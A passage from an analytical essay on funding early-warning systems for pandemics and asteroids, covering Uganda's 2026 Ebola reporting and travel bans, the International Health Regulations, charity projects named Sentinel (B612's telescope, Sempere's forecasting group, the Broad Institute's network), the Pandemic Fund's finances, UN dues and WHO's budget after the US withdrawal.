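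Uganda had a similar experience in May 2026, when it announced cases of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola, shortly after the Democratic Republic of Congo raised the alarm. Pulse Uganda's *More countries impose travel restrictions on Uganda* (2026) reports that Jordan and Bahrain suspended entry for many travellers from 19 May, and that the United States, Canada and Mexico also imposed bans. By 9 June Uganda had 19 confirmed cases and two deaths. The Independent's *Tourism, aviation, hospitality, the victims of travel advisories* (2026) reports that tour operators were refunding cancelled trips and the airline KLM had suspended flights.

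WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called the Ebola travel restrictions on Uganda unnecessary because the country was reporting openly, according to allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026). Uganda declared itself free of Ebola on 28 July, but the United States, Canada, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates still had restrictions in August, according to Pulse Uganda's *Ugandan Government pushed to impose retaliatory ban on Emirates flights* (2026).

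Even then, the restrictions may have had some use, because the outbreak was still serious in Congo and travellers could bring the virus across the border. Uganda itself had suspended direct flights, buses and ferries to Congo for four weeks. But foreign governments that keep restrictions after a country has controlled its outbreak give the next country less reason to report an outbreak.

Uganda's decision to report fits the model better if the model includes other countries' suspicion. WHO's *Second Meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) explains that Bundibugyo virus had no approved vaccine or treatment, so outside help was worth less than in some other Ebola outbreaks. But because an outbreak in a neighboring country was already public, Uganda would probably have faced some restrictions even if it had reported nothing.

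The model also treats a country as a single decision-maker, but a report may have to pass through several officials. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, a survey of field epidemiologists, found that some officials block reports before they reach the national government. Of the 56 respondents, 45 per cent thought paying for or rewarding reports had a high impact, while 63 per cent thought the same of teaching people why reporting matters. Compensating a finance ministry may do little to encourage a district doctor to report if the doctor fears a superior's reaction.

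### What the health regulations require

When SARS began, the International Health Regulations required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Under those rules, Peru had a duty to report its cholera in 1991, but China had no duty to report SARS. Governments agreed on much broader regulations in 2005 and amended them in 2024. The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025.

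A government must now notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international health emergency, and must keep sharing what it learns. If WHO asks about a rumour, the government has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply. The latest amendments also create a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency.

The regulations also require other governments to give WHO their public-health reasons if they restrict travel substantially more than it recommends, but WHO can't force them to lift the restrictions. The regulations don't penalise a government that fails to report, either. A penalty would be hard to use anyway, since WHO might discover the concealment only after an epidemic had begun, when few governments would want to punish the country further.

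### Paying countries that report

No international fund automatically compensates a country for the trade and tourism it loses by reporting. The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations set up a financial mechanism, but it is meant to help countries build the health capacities the regulations require. Countries may receive emergency aid after an outbreak, but that money is for the response and doesn't depend on how much they lost by reporting.

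*Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance*, a 2012 review of diseases that spread from animals to people, mentions an existing proposal for a global fund to compensate countries that report outbreaks. The United States has a domestic version of this incentive. States report diseases to the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention voluntarily, but the agency often ties funding and training to reporting, according to Barnett and Sorenson's *Infectious disease surveillance in the US and the UK*.

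Think Global Health's October 2026 article proposes a fund or insurance scheme that would pay when WHO declares an international health emergency or a pandemic emergency. Poorer countries would receive more, and rich countries nothing. The amounts would be fixed in advance, so money could arrive within days without a long damage assessment.

Fixed payments are fast, but may be too small to change a government's decision. A payment of $100 million would not persuade the country in the worked example, which needs $190 million. If only an emergency triggers the payment, a country that reports early and contains its outbreak may receive nothing, yet could still suffer travel bans. A country that hides its outbreak until it becomes an emergency could still qualify, unless the fund also checks when the government first knew. Paying for prompt, verified reports instead would avoid both problems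 with the trigger, but the fund would need to investigate the reports before paying.

Compensation could also make governments less careful about preventing outbreaks. Laxminarayan and Malani raise this concern about outside help, comparing it to bailing out banks that take excessive risks. They still recommend more medical help and perhaps payments to offset sanctions. They oppose limits on sanctions, particularly sanctions based on suspicion. Their case against limits is weaker for sanctions that follow a report, because their own condition for reporting implies that milder sanctions would encourage governments to report. They do suggest making sanctions proportional to the outbreak's size at the time the country reports it, which would reward early reporting without a fund.

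## What charities and nonprofits can pay for

A charity can pay for a warning system without waiting for a treaty, a vote in parliament or a promise from another government. Its donors may also care about strangers in a way finance ministries rarely do. But each donor can still let the others pay, and few could fund a large system alone.

Three unrelated nonprofit projects are called Sentinel: the B612 Foundation's asteroid telescope, Nuño Sempere's forecasting group and the Broad Institute's network for detecting outbreaks in Africa. Their funding has differed widely, and only the telescope needed hundreds of millions of dollars before it could operate.

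### The B612 Foundation's telescope

The former astronauts Ed Lu and Rusty Schweickart founded B612 with several colleagues in 2002 to work on deflecting asteroids. They concluded that deflection was feasible and that finding the asteroids in time was the harder problem. In June 2012 they announced an infrared space telescope that would orbit the Sun near Venus and point away from the Sun, so that glare would not hide asteroids near the Earth's orbit. They aimed to find 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids over 140 metres across.

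Science's *The Save-the-World Foundation* put the telescope's cost at $450 million. About $250 million would go to the contractor, Ball Aerospace, and the rest would pay for the launch, operations and staff. Lu planned to raise the money the way museums do. According to The Space Review's *A private effort to watch the skies*, he told reporters that the telescope would cost less than the building they were in, the $500 million California Academy of Sciences. Donors who gave at least $25,000 would get briefings, webinars and trips to scientific events.

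By August 2013 the campaign aimed to raise $20 million by the new year, then at least $40 million a year for a decade. Its head of fundraising told Science that the first $20 million was "in various stages in the pipeline", but most of that money never arrived. The table shows B612's income and spending in millions of dollars, from the tax filings in ProPublica's *B612 Foundation*.

| Year | Revenue | Spending |
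|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1.20 | 1.08 |
| 2013 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| 2014 | 4.20 | 1.37 |
| 2015 | 0.74 | 1.21 |
| 2016 | 1.90 | 0.90 |

B612's revenue over the five years was about $9.7 million, or 2 per cent of the telescope's $450 million cost, and that money supported the whole organisation. At that rate, B612 would have needed more than 230 years to cover the cost. Reporters covering the campaign in 2015 had returns only up to 2013, so they missed its best year, 2014, but the $4.2 million received that year was still only about a tenth of the yearly target.

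B612 also depended on a few people. The B612 Foundation's *Annual Progress Report 2017* (2017) mentions donors from 46 countries but lists only three gifts of between $1 million and $5 million. If those three arrived between 2012 and 2017, they made up at least a quarter of what B612 received in those years.

### What NASA had promised

NASA signed an agreement with B612 in 2012 to support the telescope, but ended it in 2015. Press accounts differ on what B612 lost. Physics Today's *NASA ends support of asteroid-hunting Sentinel project* (2015) reported that NASA was to provide nearly $30 million towards the telescope's development. If so, B612 would have lost more money than it had raised in total.

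NASA had agreed to provide services, not money, if B612 met its milestones. It would provide technical advice, data analysis and use of the Deep Space Network, the antennas NASA uses to communicate with distant spacecraft. *NASA Drops Partnership with Private Asteroid Hunt*, Scientific American's reprint of the Nature report that the Physics Today item summarizes, describes this as "assistance worth roughly $30 million".

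SpaceNews also reported that the agreement included no exchange of funds, and Lu (2013), in *Testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives*, called NASA's support "non-financial". The agreement was nonreimbursable, and NASA's sample clause for such agreements states that no money will pass between the parties and each will pay for its own part. NASA did spend about $200,000 and use 500 hours of staff time on its own part, and it had set aside funds for its future share of the work, which probably explains why cash support was reported.

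*NASA Terminates Space Act Agreement with B612 Foundation for Sentinel Spacecraft* lists the agreement's four milestones: the start of Ball's contract in November 2012, design reviews in October 2013 and October 2014, and a launch in December 2016. In July 2014 the head of NASA's asteroid programme said that B612 had met none of those due so far. Lu had told Congress in 2013 that B612 had passed its first major review, but that review was one of B612's own eight steps, not one of NASA's four milestones.

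The schedule was unrealistic from the start. The agreement Lu signed on 19 June 2012 set a launch date of December 2016. Nine days later, B612 announced a launch in 2017 or 2018. By June 2015, Lu was hoping for late 2019, but only if substantial funding came soon.

NASA sent formal notice on 13 August 2015, after six months of talks. It said this was because B612 had not begun developing the spacecraft and NASA could no longer afford to reserve funds for it. The notice may have put off some donors, but it can't explain the shortage of money, which had already caused the delays.

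### Why donors gave so little

Free riding may partly explain why donors have given so little, but they can also free ride on many causes that raise far more, so something else must have discouraged them too.

Donors to a museum often get something in return, such as their name on a wing. An analyst quoted by SpaceNews in 2012 warned that it would be harder to raise money for a faraway space telescope meant to warn of a distant danger than for a local opera house or science museum. Rich Americans had paid for great telescopes before. Alexander MacDonald, an economist at NASA, calculated that the Mount Wilson and Yerkes observatories would have cost $408 million and $441 million in 2008 dollars, measured as shares of the US economy. But Yerkes carries its benefactor's name, and donors can show people a telescope on a hilltop more easily than one near Venus.

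A telescope is also a threshold good, because a partly built one finds no asteroids. Suppose a donor cares equally about everyone on Earth, and so has no wish to free ride, and thinks the finished telescope would be worth three times its cost. To her, a $5 million gift produces $15 million of benefit if the telescope flies and nothing if it doesn't, so she should give only if she thinks the chance of success is above one in three. After five years the project had raised 2 per cent of the money it needed, and hardly anyone would have put the chance that high.

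B612 planned to raise the money in phases, each tied to a milestone. This limited how much early donors could lose, but their gifts would be largely wasted if later donors didn't come forward. A single billionaire could have solved this problem by paying for the whole system, as the large country does in the earlier example.

A rich donor who pays for only the first part of a project may not be enough to complete it or keep it running. The Allen Telescope Array, a group of radio dishes in California that searches for signals from other civilisations, is named after the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who gave a large early donation. The SETI Institute, the nonprofit that runs it, planned 350 dishes but had only 42 in 2012. It had to raise over $200,000 from small donors to restart the array after losing support from the University of California, Berkeley. An incomplete array can still do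 some useful work, unlike an incomplete spacecraft.

Donors also had reasons to doubt the design. Tim Spahr, who ran the Minor Planet Center, pointed out that B612 advertised the telescope as a way to prevent another Tunguska, the 1908 explosion that flattened 2,000 square kilometres of Siberian forest. Asteroids of the size that caused it, about 40 metres across, are easier to find from nearer the Earth. Spahr and Amy Mainzer, who led a rival NASA proposal called NEOCam, also worried about B612's plan to transmit only images in which something had moved. Mainzer said that discarding the rest would be like halving the telescope's aperture, because most newly discovered objects are barely bright enough to detect. B612's mission director replied that the telescope was designed to find asteroids over 140 metres across, and that the team was confident in its orbit for that purpose.

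The price may have been too low as well. A 2010 report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government, listed a cost of $600 million for a similar telescope proposed by Ball. NASA's NEO Surveyor is costing about twice that. The designs differ, and the fixed price B612 had negotiated with Ball would have protected it from some overruns. But a donor who expected the usual overruns would have thought success even less likely.

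Finally, donors could see that publicly funded telescopes might do the same work. Construction of the Large Synoptic Survey Telescope, a publicly supported telescope in Chile, began in 2014, and NASA was considering NEOCam. A donor who stayed out for this reason was letting taxpayers pay, but may also have been avoiding duplication. The evidence doesn't show exactly how much each cause contributed. The threshold and the doubts about the mission could have stopped the private telescope even if no donor had wanted to free ride.

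### Whether the promise delayed a public telescope

A private fundraising campaign can reduce total funding if a government spends less because it expects the donations and the campaign then fails. Donations that do arrive usually raise the total, even if they crowd out some public money.

There are signs that B612's plan for a privately funded asteroid survey kept NASA from investing in one. When Congress pressed NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, on asteroid detection in 2013, he said of B612 that "they are doing what we need to do". At a hearing the same year, one congressman congratulated B612's Ed Lu "for not using taxpayer dollars", according to Courthouse News. Scientific American's *Private-Sector Plan to Spot Earth-Threatening Asteroids Struggles to Launch* reports that NASA told an advisory panel in January 2015 that it was re-examining its reliance on the private sector for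 a space survey. Mark Sykes, a member of the NEOCam team, said that "the promise of something for free" had kept NASA from making the investment itself.

Sykes had an interest in the matter, and the dates only partly support his claim. NASA received proposals for NEOCam in 2006 and 2010, before B612's announcement, and did not build it. The proposal became a finalist in September 2015, soon after the agreement with B612 ended, but NASA chose other missions and gave NEOCam only enough money to continue studies. NASA committed to the telescope's full cost in 2022, seven years after it stopped relying on B612. B612's promise may have delayed the public project by a few years, but tight budgets and competition from other science missions clearly mattered too.

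### What B612 did next

In 2016 B612 stopped raising money for its telescope and endorsed NEOCam and the telescope in Chile instead. A spokeswoman had said in 2015 that B612 announced its project only because nobody else was solving the problem, and that it would support anyone who did.

The next year B612 created the Asteroid Institute, a small research group, and turned to asteroids under 140 metres. Lu told SpaceNews that he imagined using five to ten small satellites with synthetic tracking, in which a computer shifts and adds together many short exposures to follow a moving object. This makes faint asteroids visible through a small telescope. B612 tested the technique on images from an Earth-observation satellite that its operators had turned to face outwards. The software found a known asteroid that was fainter than the background noise in any single image. Finding an unknown asteroid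 is harder because the software has to try many possible paths.

B612 now works mainly on software. In 2024 it identified 27,500 new asteroids in old telescope images, according to its tax return, reproduced in Siviq's *B612 Foundation*. Most asteroids stay between Mars and Jupiter, so the total is a better measure of how well the method works than of any reduction in danger. Astronomers had already paid for the images out of other budgets.

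This work suits a charity's income much better, because a small research group can use each extra million as it comes. B612's revenue averaged about $2.9 million a year from 2017 to 2024, compared with $1.9 million during the telescope campaign. Revenue reached a record $5.6 million in 2024, but about $2 million of that was non-cash gifts, and unpaid pledges rose by another $2 million.

### Sempere's forecasting group

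Nuño Sempere's Sentinel costs far less than a telescope. A few part-time forecasters read the news, judge which events could become global catastrophes and publish a free weekly brief. According to its fundraising appeal, *Sentinel* by rai and NunoSempere (2025), in November 2025 the group had $700,000 toward a budget of about $1.6 million. It was spending about $300,000 a year, so this would last a little over two years at that rate, or about five months at the full budget.

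The argument for funding early-warning systems is that advances in AI will make dangers more frequent and faster-moving, so someone should watch for them every week. One proposal is to scan about 100,000 Reddit forums for early signs of AI incidents, new diseases or unrest. Scanning them all once would cost about $50,000, at roughly 50 cents per forum.

The brief had 3,936 subscribers, of whom 39 (1 per cent) paid. They brought in $26,100 a year, about 9 per cent of the group's spending. A supporter of Nuño's earlier appeal, in 2024, wrote that he would pay at least $5 a week for the brief, which was free. If every subscriber paid $5 a week, the group would collect about $1 million a year. Most readers presumably value the brief less than he does, and a compulsory charge would drive many away, making them less likely to hear a warning. But some of those who don't pay must be free riding,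 since they value the brief enough to pay something for it.

Doubts about the group's value explain the shortfall at least as well. Another donor wrote in 2024 that he had learned interesting things from the brief but hadn't yet changed any decisions because of it, although he expected to get early warning from it if bird flu became serious. The group estimates that full funding would reduce existential risk by 0.035 percentage points, with a range from 0.004 to 0.11. Even the low end would be good value by the group's benchmark of $20 million per 0.01 percentage points. But nobody can check such an estimate against experience, and the founders warn that it may be too optimistic.

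The funding shortage has also affected what Sentinel, the forecasting group, can do after a warning. Sentinel wanted $425,000 for an alert system, a head of emergency response, practice drills and a fund that it could spend within a day. It had raised nothing for these and had cut back its emergency work during 2025. Sentinel said in its appeal that much of its impact depends on how people use its forecasts in a crisis, which matches the earlier finding that a warning is useless without a response. In July 2026 it still listed funding among its bottlenecks on its website and described its emergency team as "somewhat inactive".

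### ProMED and the cost of staying free

ProMED is much older than Sempere's group and has a stronger record so far. Since 1994 it has emailed anyone who signs up reports of disease outbreaks that specialists have checked and commented on. On 30 December 2019 it sent one of the first international alerts about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan.

ProMED's host, the International Society for Infectious Diseases, announced in July 2023 that it was short of money. It planned to charge for subscriptions and restrict access to ProMED's archive, and complained that others were copying and reselling its reports. In early August, 21 of ProMED's moderators and editors suspended their work, objecting to unpaid stipends and saying they had lost confidence in the Society's management. ProMED survived, but it had come close to collapse after nearly three decades of successful alerts.

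Free riding is easier to see here than in the telescope's case. Health agencies and companies plainly valued the reports, since they used them and some even resold them, but the reports did not bring in enough income to pay their writers. Donors had little reason to doubt that the method worked. Poor management may have made the crisis worse, but better management would not have made those who copied the reports pay for them.

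Charging readers could make ProMED worse at detecting outbreaks as well as less widely read. The service gets many of its tips from readers, and a subscription fee could put off doctors in poor countries.

### The Broad Institute's outbreak network

The third Sentinel is the best evidence that charity can pay for warning on a large scale. The Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts, runs it with the Institute of Genomics and Global Health at Redeemer's University in Nigeria. The MacArthur Foundation awarded the project $100 million to expand over five years.

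The network develops cheap tests for dangerous viruses, builds software for sharing the results and trains local health workers to use both. The Audacious Project, which gathers large donors behind ambitious proposals, backed the network before MacArthur did. Its *A global surveillance network to stop the next pandemic before it starts* describes an earlier plan, under which health workers would identify a high-priority virus within an hour, any other virus known to infect people within a day, and one new to science within a week. The work began in West and Central Africa, where 42 per cent of the deaths in outbreaks reported by WHO in 2018 and 2019 occurred. Targeting regions with so many outbreak deaths makes a partial surveillance system worthwhile.

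The table compares it with the other two projects of the same name.

| | B612's telescope campaign | Sempere's forecasting group | Broad Institute's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $9.7 million raised | $700,000 in hand | $100 million awarded |
| Period | 2012–2016 | As of November 2025 | Five years |
| Yearly average | $1.9 million raised | $300,000 spent | $20 million |
| Main dependence | A few gifts of $1–5 million | Donations, with 9 per cent of costs from subscribers | One foundation |

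The outbreak network had several advantages over the telescope. Its founders had worked on Ebola, Zika and Lassa fever, so MacArthur could judge them on results. The project could also be useful in part, since one trained laboratory helps even if the next never opens. And MacArthur made the whole award itself, so it did not have to rely on other donors to complete it. A foundation that exists to give money away and can choose to pay for a whole project is less tempted to free ride.

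The results of this funding are less certain. According to MacArthur Foundation's *Sentinel*, the network has trained more than 3,000 health workers from 53 African countries, an average of fewer than 60 per country. The foundation also credits the network with helping to slow mpox in Sierra Leone, but MacArthur has an interest in this being true, and an outbreak can slow for other reasons. The time from the first case to detection would be a better test of the network than the number of people trained.

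Even $100 million is small compared with some of the needs. It would have covered less than a quarter of the cost of B612's telescope and about a twelfth of NEO Surveyor's. The World Bank and WHO estimated a $10.5 billion gap in international finance for pandemic preparedness, and the yearly $20 million would cover about 0.2 per cent of it.

### Handing a system over to governments

Supporters of philanthropy often argue that charities don't have to pay for a system forever, because they can start quickly, find out what works and persuade a government to take over the cost. Charities can indeed start quickly. Lu says that B612 chose and hired its ten leading experts in about two weeks, and Sempere's group achieved fairly broad coverage with five part-time forecasters. Synthetic tracking and the Broad Institute's tests also show that charities can try methods before a government is ready to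 commit to them.

There is much less evidence of governments taking over. NASA's NEO Surveyor does the job B612 wanted done, but it grew out of NEOCam, which NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory first proposed six years before B612's announcement. B612 may have helped build support for the mission by co-founding Asteroid Day, an annual awareness campaign that the UN recognised in 2016, and through Lu's testimony to Congress. But Congress had ordered the survey in 2005, and the asteroid that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in February 2013 did more than any campaign to get legislators' attention.

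No government has taken over ProMED or Sempere's group either. The Broad Institute's network comes closest, because its tests and data systems supported Sierra Leone's national response to mpox. It plans to use MacArthur's money to expand from regional to national coverage in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, and to start work in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Senegal. But a government can adopt the tools without paying for them. If the four countries split the cost equally, each would need to pay $5 million a year to replace the $20 million a year that stops when the award ends. That would be a much heavier burden for Sierra Leone than for Nigeria, and other countries would benefit from the warnings whether or not either paid.

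## Pledges and dues from governments

When the MacArthur award ends, governments are the most likely to have enough money to keep the Broad Institute's network running. They pay for shared systems mainly through voluntary and assessed contributions. A voluntary contribution is money a government chooses to give, often earmarked for a purpose it names. An assessed contribution is the compulsory dues that a member state pays to an international body under an agreed formula.

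Each government decides how much voluntary money to give, and the body plans around what it expects to receive. With dues, the members first agree on a budget and then divide the cost among themselves. The Pandemic Fund depends on voluntary money, the organisation that monitors nuclear tests depends mainly on dues, and WHO uses both.

### From pledge to payment at the Pandemic Fund

The Pandemic Fund makes grants to low- and middle-income countries for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers. The G20, a group of large economies, launched it in November 2022, and the World Bank hosts it. On its board, donor governments have nine votes in total, recipient governments have nine, civil society groups have two and foundations have one.

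A donor first makes a pledge, which the World Bank's *Pandemic Fund Trust Fund Financial Report* (2025) defines as an expression of intent. The donor then signs an agreement with the bank and pays, often in instalments. After the board awards a grant, the bank sends the money to an agency such as WHO or UNICEF, which helps the recipient country run the project. The table shows how much money had reached each stage by 30 June 2025.

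| Stage | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Donors had pledged or signed for | 2,672 |
| Donors had signed for | 2,255 |
| Donors had paid | 1,732 |
| The board had committed | 925 |
| The bank had sent out for projects | 225 |

Nearly three years after the Fund was created, about 8% of the money pledged had reached the agencies running projects. The unspent balance had earned $169 million in investment income, three-quarters as much as the projects had received.

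Some of this delay is normal, because the bank pays for projects in stages and has to hold cash for grants that the board has already approved. But another $975 million was available for new grants, more than the Fund has awarded in any single round, so a lack of donations was not slowing it down at that point. The Fund had predicted in its 2024 appeal, *Building Pandemic Resilience*, that most of its money would be gone by June 2025.

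The later stages depend heavily on the United States, which had paid $700 million, 40 per cent of all the cash. It had also pledged $417 million without signing an agreement, and no other donor had unsigned pledges. In July 2024 the US promised $667 million, according to Reuters' *Pandemic Fund by World Bank draws over $700 million from US, Germany* (2024). If its recorded total of $1,117 million includes that promise, it had paid its earlier pledges in full but only $250 million of the new one.

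The 2024 appeal sought $2 billion for the two years from July 2025, on top of the $2 billion that 27 donors had provided at the start. Donors promised $982 million in the first three months and slightly over $1 billion by December 2024, according to the Pandemic Fund's *Building a Pandemic-Resilient World* (2024). In June 2026 the Pandemic Fund (2026) still put its total pledges since 2022 at nearly $3 billion. If that total still included the unsigned American pledge, the campaign had raised about half of its target with a year left in the period.

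Voluntary pledges can be reliable. CREWS, a fund for weather warnings in poor countries, had received $141.2 million of the $142.4 million that donors had pledged since 2016, according to CREWS's *Fund contributions*. But the pledges did not meet demand for the fund's money, and in June 2026 CREWS (2026) reported a shortfall of $98.2 million.

### What the grants pay for

The Pandemic Fund has awarded about $1.4 billion in three rounds: $338 million in July 2023, $547 million in September and October 2024, and $499.6 million on 12 February 2026. Countries asked for $2.56 billion in the first round and $4.59 billion in the second, in total about eight times what they received. This is evidence of a shortage, though countries competing for grants have little reason to ask for less than the maximum. The awards include the agencies' fees, which were about 7 per cent of the money in the first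 two rounds.

Pandemic Fund's *Announcement* (2025) reports that the board had approved the third round in November 2025, so formal allocation took almost another three months. The Pandemic Fund (2026) lists 20 projects. Fourteen are in single countries and share $286 million, three groups of countries share $93 million, and three regional bodies share $120 million. Cross-border projects therefore received 43 per cent of the money, including $40 million for Africa's public health agency, Africa CDC, to link networks across the continent. Among the single-country grants, Bangladesh received $25 million for a surveillance and early-warning system covering people and animals.

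A chart in the Fund's 2024 appeal divides the first-round grants by purpose, though the list does not. Surveillance received $128 million, or 38 per cent, and laboratories received $92 million, or 27 per cent. If the third round was divided the same way, surveillance received about $190 million, and surveillance and laboratories together received about $325 million. It is reasonable to count much of that total as spending on warning, because a clinic that cannot get a sample tested will struggle to identify a new disease.

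There is some evidence that the money has improved detection. The Pandemic Fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026) reports 271 new surveillance sites, including 103 at ports, airports and border crossings. It also reports that 52 per cent of the 31 outbreaks the Fund's projects tracked met the 7-1-7 target, up from 14 per cent in the previous report. However, the earlier percentage came from very few outbreaks, and governments that choose to track their speed may already be better prepared than others.

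The Fund claims that its grants attract other funding rather than crowd it out, with each dollar bringing in seven more. It counts $4.0 billion from recipient countries' own budgets and $6.1 billion in co-financing from development banks and other international bodies.

The seven-to-one ratio measures how much other money accompanies a grant, not how much the grant caused others to spend. In the first round, Cambodia's project combined a $19 million grant with $395 million of co-financing, nearly a quarter of all co-financing in that round. A grant of that size might well have changed how the agencies used the $395 million, but they would probably have spent some of it anyway. The totals also include in-kind contributions, and the Fund's first progress report assumes that everyone will deliver what the project proposals promised.

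### How much preparedness needs

In 2022, the World Bank and WHO estimated that low- and middle-income countries would need an additional $10.5 billion a year in international funding for pandemic preparedness over five years. The estimate assumes that these countries will contribute about twice as much themselves, for a total of over $30 billion a year. In 2021, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19, called for a fund that would raise about $5 billion to $10 billion a year, with governments committing to contribute for 10 to 15 years. That amount is for preparedness between pandemics and excludes the much larger sums that governments would need once a pandemic had begun.

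Both estimates cover more than an early-warning system, because they include parts of the response, such as emergency staff and supplies. The Pandemic Fund's own estimate is a little closer to the cost of early warning alone. It puts the international money needed for surveillance, laboratories and health workers at $4 billion to $5 billion a year.

If the Fund's three rounds of grants and the money accompanying them are spent over three years, the grants alone come to about $460 million a year, or 4 per cent of the $10.5 billion. If all the international co-financing is also new money, the total is $2.5 billion a year, or 24 per cent. The true contribution is somewhere between these figures, and probably well below the higher one, because development banks would presumably have paid for some of these projects anyway. They were already the largest external source of preparedness money before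 the Fund existed, according to the World Bank's *Establishment of a Financial Intermediary Fund for Pandemic Prevention Preparedness and Response*.

The same uncertainty affects the Fund's plan for closing the gap of $4 billion to $5 billion. The Fund hoped to award $1 billion a year and attract $4.80 of international co-financing for each dollar, which would more than cover the gap. If none of the co-financing were new money, the plan would cover only a fifth to a quarter of the gap.

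### Why money follows disasters

The Pandemic Fund says it aims to break a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily after an outbreak and then lose interest. Its own creation fits the panic half of that cycle. SARS, an influenza pandemic, MERS, Ebola and Zika each did serious damage between 2003 and 2016, but governments created a fund dedicated to preparedness only after COVID-19 had killed millions of people.

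According to the Fund's accounts, donors paid $1,284 million between September 2022 and June 2024, or about $700 million a year. In the following year they paid $448 million, more than a third below that rate. Total pledges barely changed between December 2024 and June 2026.

Fading interest could explain this pattern, but so could other factors. Many donors pay on a schedule they agreed in advance, and governments may have been waiting for the Fund to spend what it already had. The change of government in the United States in January 2025 also affected the largest donor. Testing the whole cycle would require comparable spending figures from before and after several outbreaks, and this series covers only the years after one.

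Elected governments may have little electoral incentive to fund preparedness. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending in American counties with how those counties voted in presidential elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster, but not for spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

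A politician who wants to be re-elected therefore has a reason to wait for the disaster rather than pay for preparedness. This is similar to Wiener's point that elections give politicians little reason to prevent rare catastrophes. It isn't free riding, since the people who would benefit from the preparedness live in the same country as the people who pay for it. Politicians probably have even less reason to fund a foreign surveillance network, because many of the people it protects cannot vote in the donor's elections.

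The study can't show that voters would oppose preparedness if they knew about it. Voters see relief cheques and rescue workers, but most never find out what their government spent on drains or drills. The study also covers only natural disasters in one country, whereas a pandemic affects nearly every voter at once. Some voters may have cared more about preparedness after COVID-19, though the Fund's receipts suggest that any such effect was brief.

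### How members set and enforce dues

Dues are less exposed to swings in public concern because a government owes them every year. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* describes the country's dues to the nuclear test-ban organisation as "a legally binding obligation of membership and a non-discretionary expenditure".

Most UN bodies calculate dues in roughly the same way:

dues = B × s / S

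Each country owes B × s/S, where B is the amount that members have agreed to raise through dues, s is the country's percentage on the United Nations scale of assessments, and S is the sum of those percentages over the body's members. Dividing by S adjusts for the difference between the body's membership and the UN's. If a body needs to raise $100 million in dues and its members make up 95 per cent of the UN scale, a country at 2 per cent owes about $2.1 million.

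The UN scale of assessments bases each country's dues on its share of world income, with reductions for poor and heavily indebted countries. No country pays less than 0.001 per cent or more than 22 per cent of the regular budget. The General Assembly reviews the scale every three years.

Basing dues on national income avoids relying on governments to disclose how much a system is worth to them, since statisticians can estimate income without that information. But the dues may not match the benefits. A landlocked country pays the same share as an equally rich island, even if the money funds tsunami warnings.

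The usual penalty for not paying is the loss of a vote. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a country loses its vote in the General Assembly when its arrears reach two full years of dues, unless the Assembly accepts that the country could not pay. The newsletter casquebleu, in *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*, estimates that American arrears could exceed $5.3 billion in 2026. The United States would then lose its vote in 2027 unless it paid enough, perhaps $1 billion, to get back under the limit.

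The rule limits a country's debt but does not make it pay on time. A country that owes $100 million a year can skip almost two years of dues and keep its vote, as long as it then pays about $100 million every year to stay just under the limit. This in effect gives it a permanent loan of nearly $200 million, which the UN has to manage without. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform*, the UN has had shortfalls since at least 2019, and its secretary-general blames them on members that pay late or not at all, particularly the United States. In June 2026 the General Assembly changed the UN's financial rules to ease the shortage temporarily.

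### WHO and the American withdrawal

When governments founded WHO in 1948, all its money came from dues, according to AFP's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal* (2025). By 2020–21, dues covered only 16 per cent of its budget. Most of the rest came from voluntary contributions, with some payments from drug and vaccine makers. WHO had identified its reliance on a few traditional donors as a major problem. In 2022 its members agreed to raise dues in steps to half of the core budget by 2030–31 at the latest.

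The United States, WHO's largest donor, gave notice of its withdrawal in January 2025 and left a year later. In May 2025 the remaining members approved a 20 per cent increase in dues, the second in a row, according to Health Policy Watch's *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget*. eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal* reports that the increase would bring in another $90 million a year.

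The increase did not make up for the American dues. Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today* gives WHO's draft figures for 2026, after the increase, with and without the United States. Dividing these figures by 1.2 gives the approximate amounts before the increase, in millions of dollars a year.

| | With the United States | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 20 per cent increase | 577 | 448 |
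| After the 20 per cent increase | 693 | 537 |

WHO's yearly income from dues fell by about $40 million, even though every remaining member's rate went up.

WHO calculated the dues with what it called the "78% model", in which the remaining members pay what they would have owed if the United States had stayed, roughly 78 per cent of the total. Dividing the missing American share among them would have required another increase of about 29 per cent on top of the 20 per cent. China was one of only two countries to speak against even the 20 per cent increase at the board meeting in early 2025. It had an obvious reason to object, since its dues were about to reach the level that the United States had been paying.

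Losing voluntary money did more damage. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and in May 2025 it was still $1.7 billion short of the smaller amount. Two years of dues at the new rate come to about $1.07 billion, so voluntary donors had to supply the other $3.1 billion, approximately, and more than half of that was still unsecured. News reports that compare the new budget with $6.8 billion for 2024–25 probably exaggerate the cut, because WHO describes the $4.2 billion as its base budget and the older total may include emergency work.

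At the new rate, dues cover about 26 per cent of the budget, up from 16 per cent. More than half of that increase comes from cutting the budget, because the same dues would have covered only 20 per cent of the original $5.3 billion.

WHO will also find it hard to raise 50 per cent of its budget from dues by 2030–31. If the two-year budget stays at $4.2 billion and the United States stays out, yearly dues will have to rise from $537 million to $1.05 billion. Two more increases of 20 per cent would bring them to only about $774 million, or 37 per cent of the budget. To reach half, members would need to approve two increases of about 40 per cent each.

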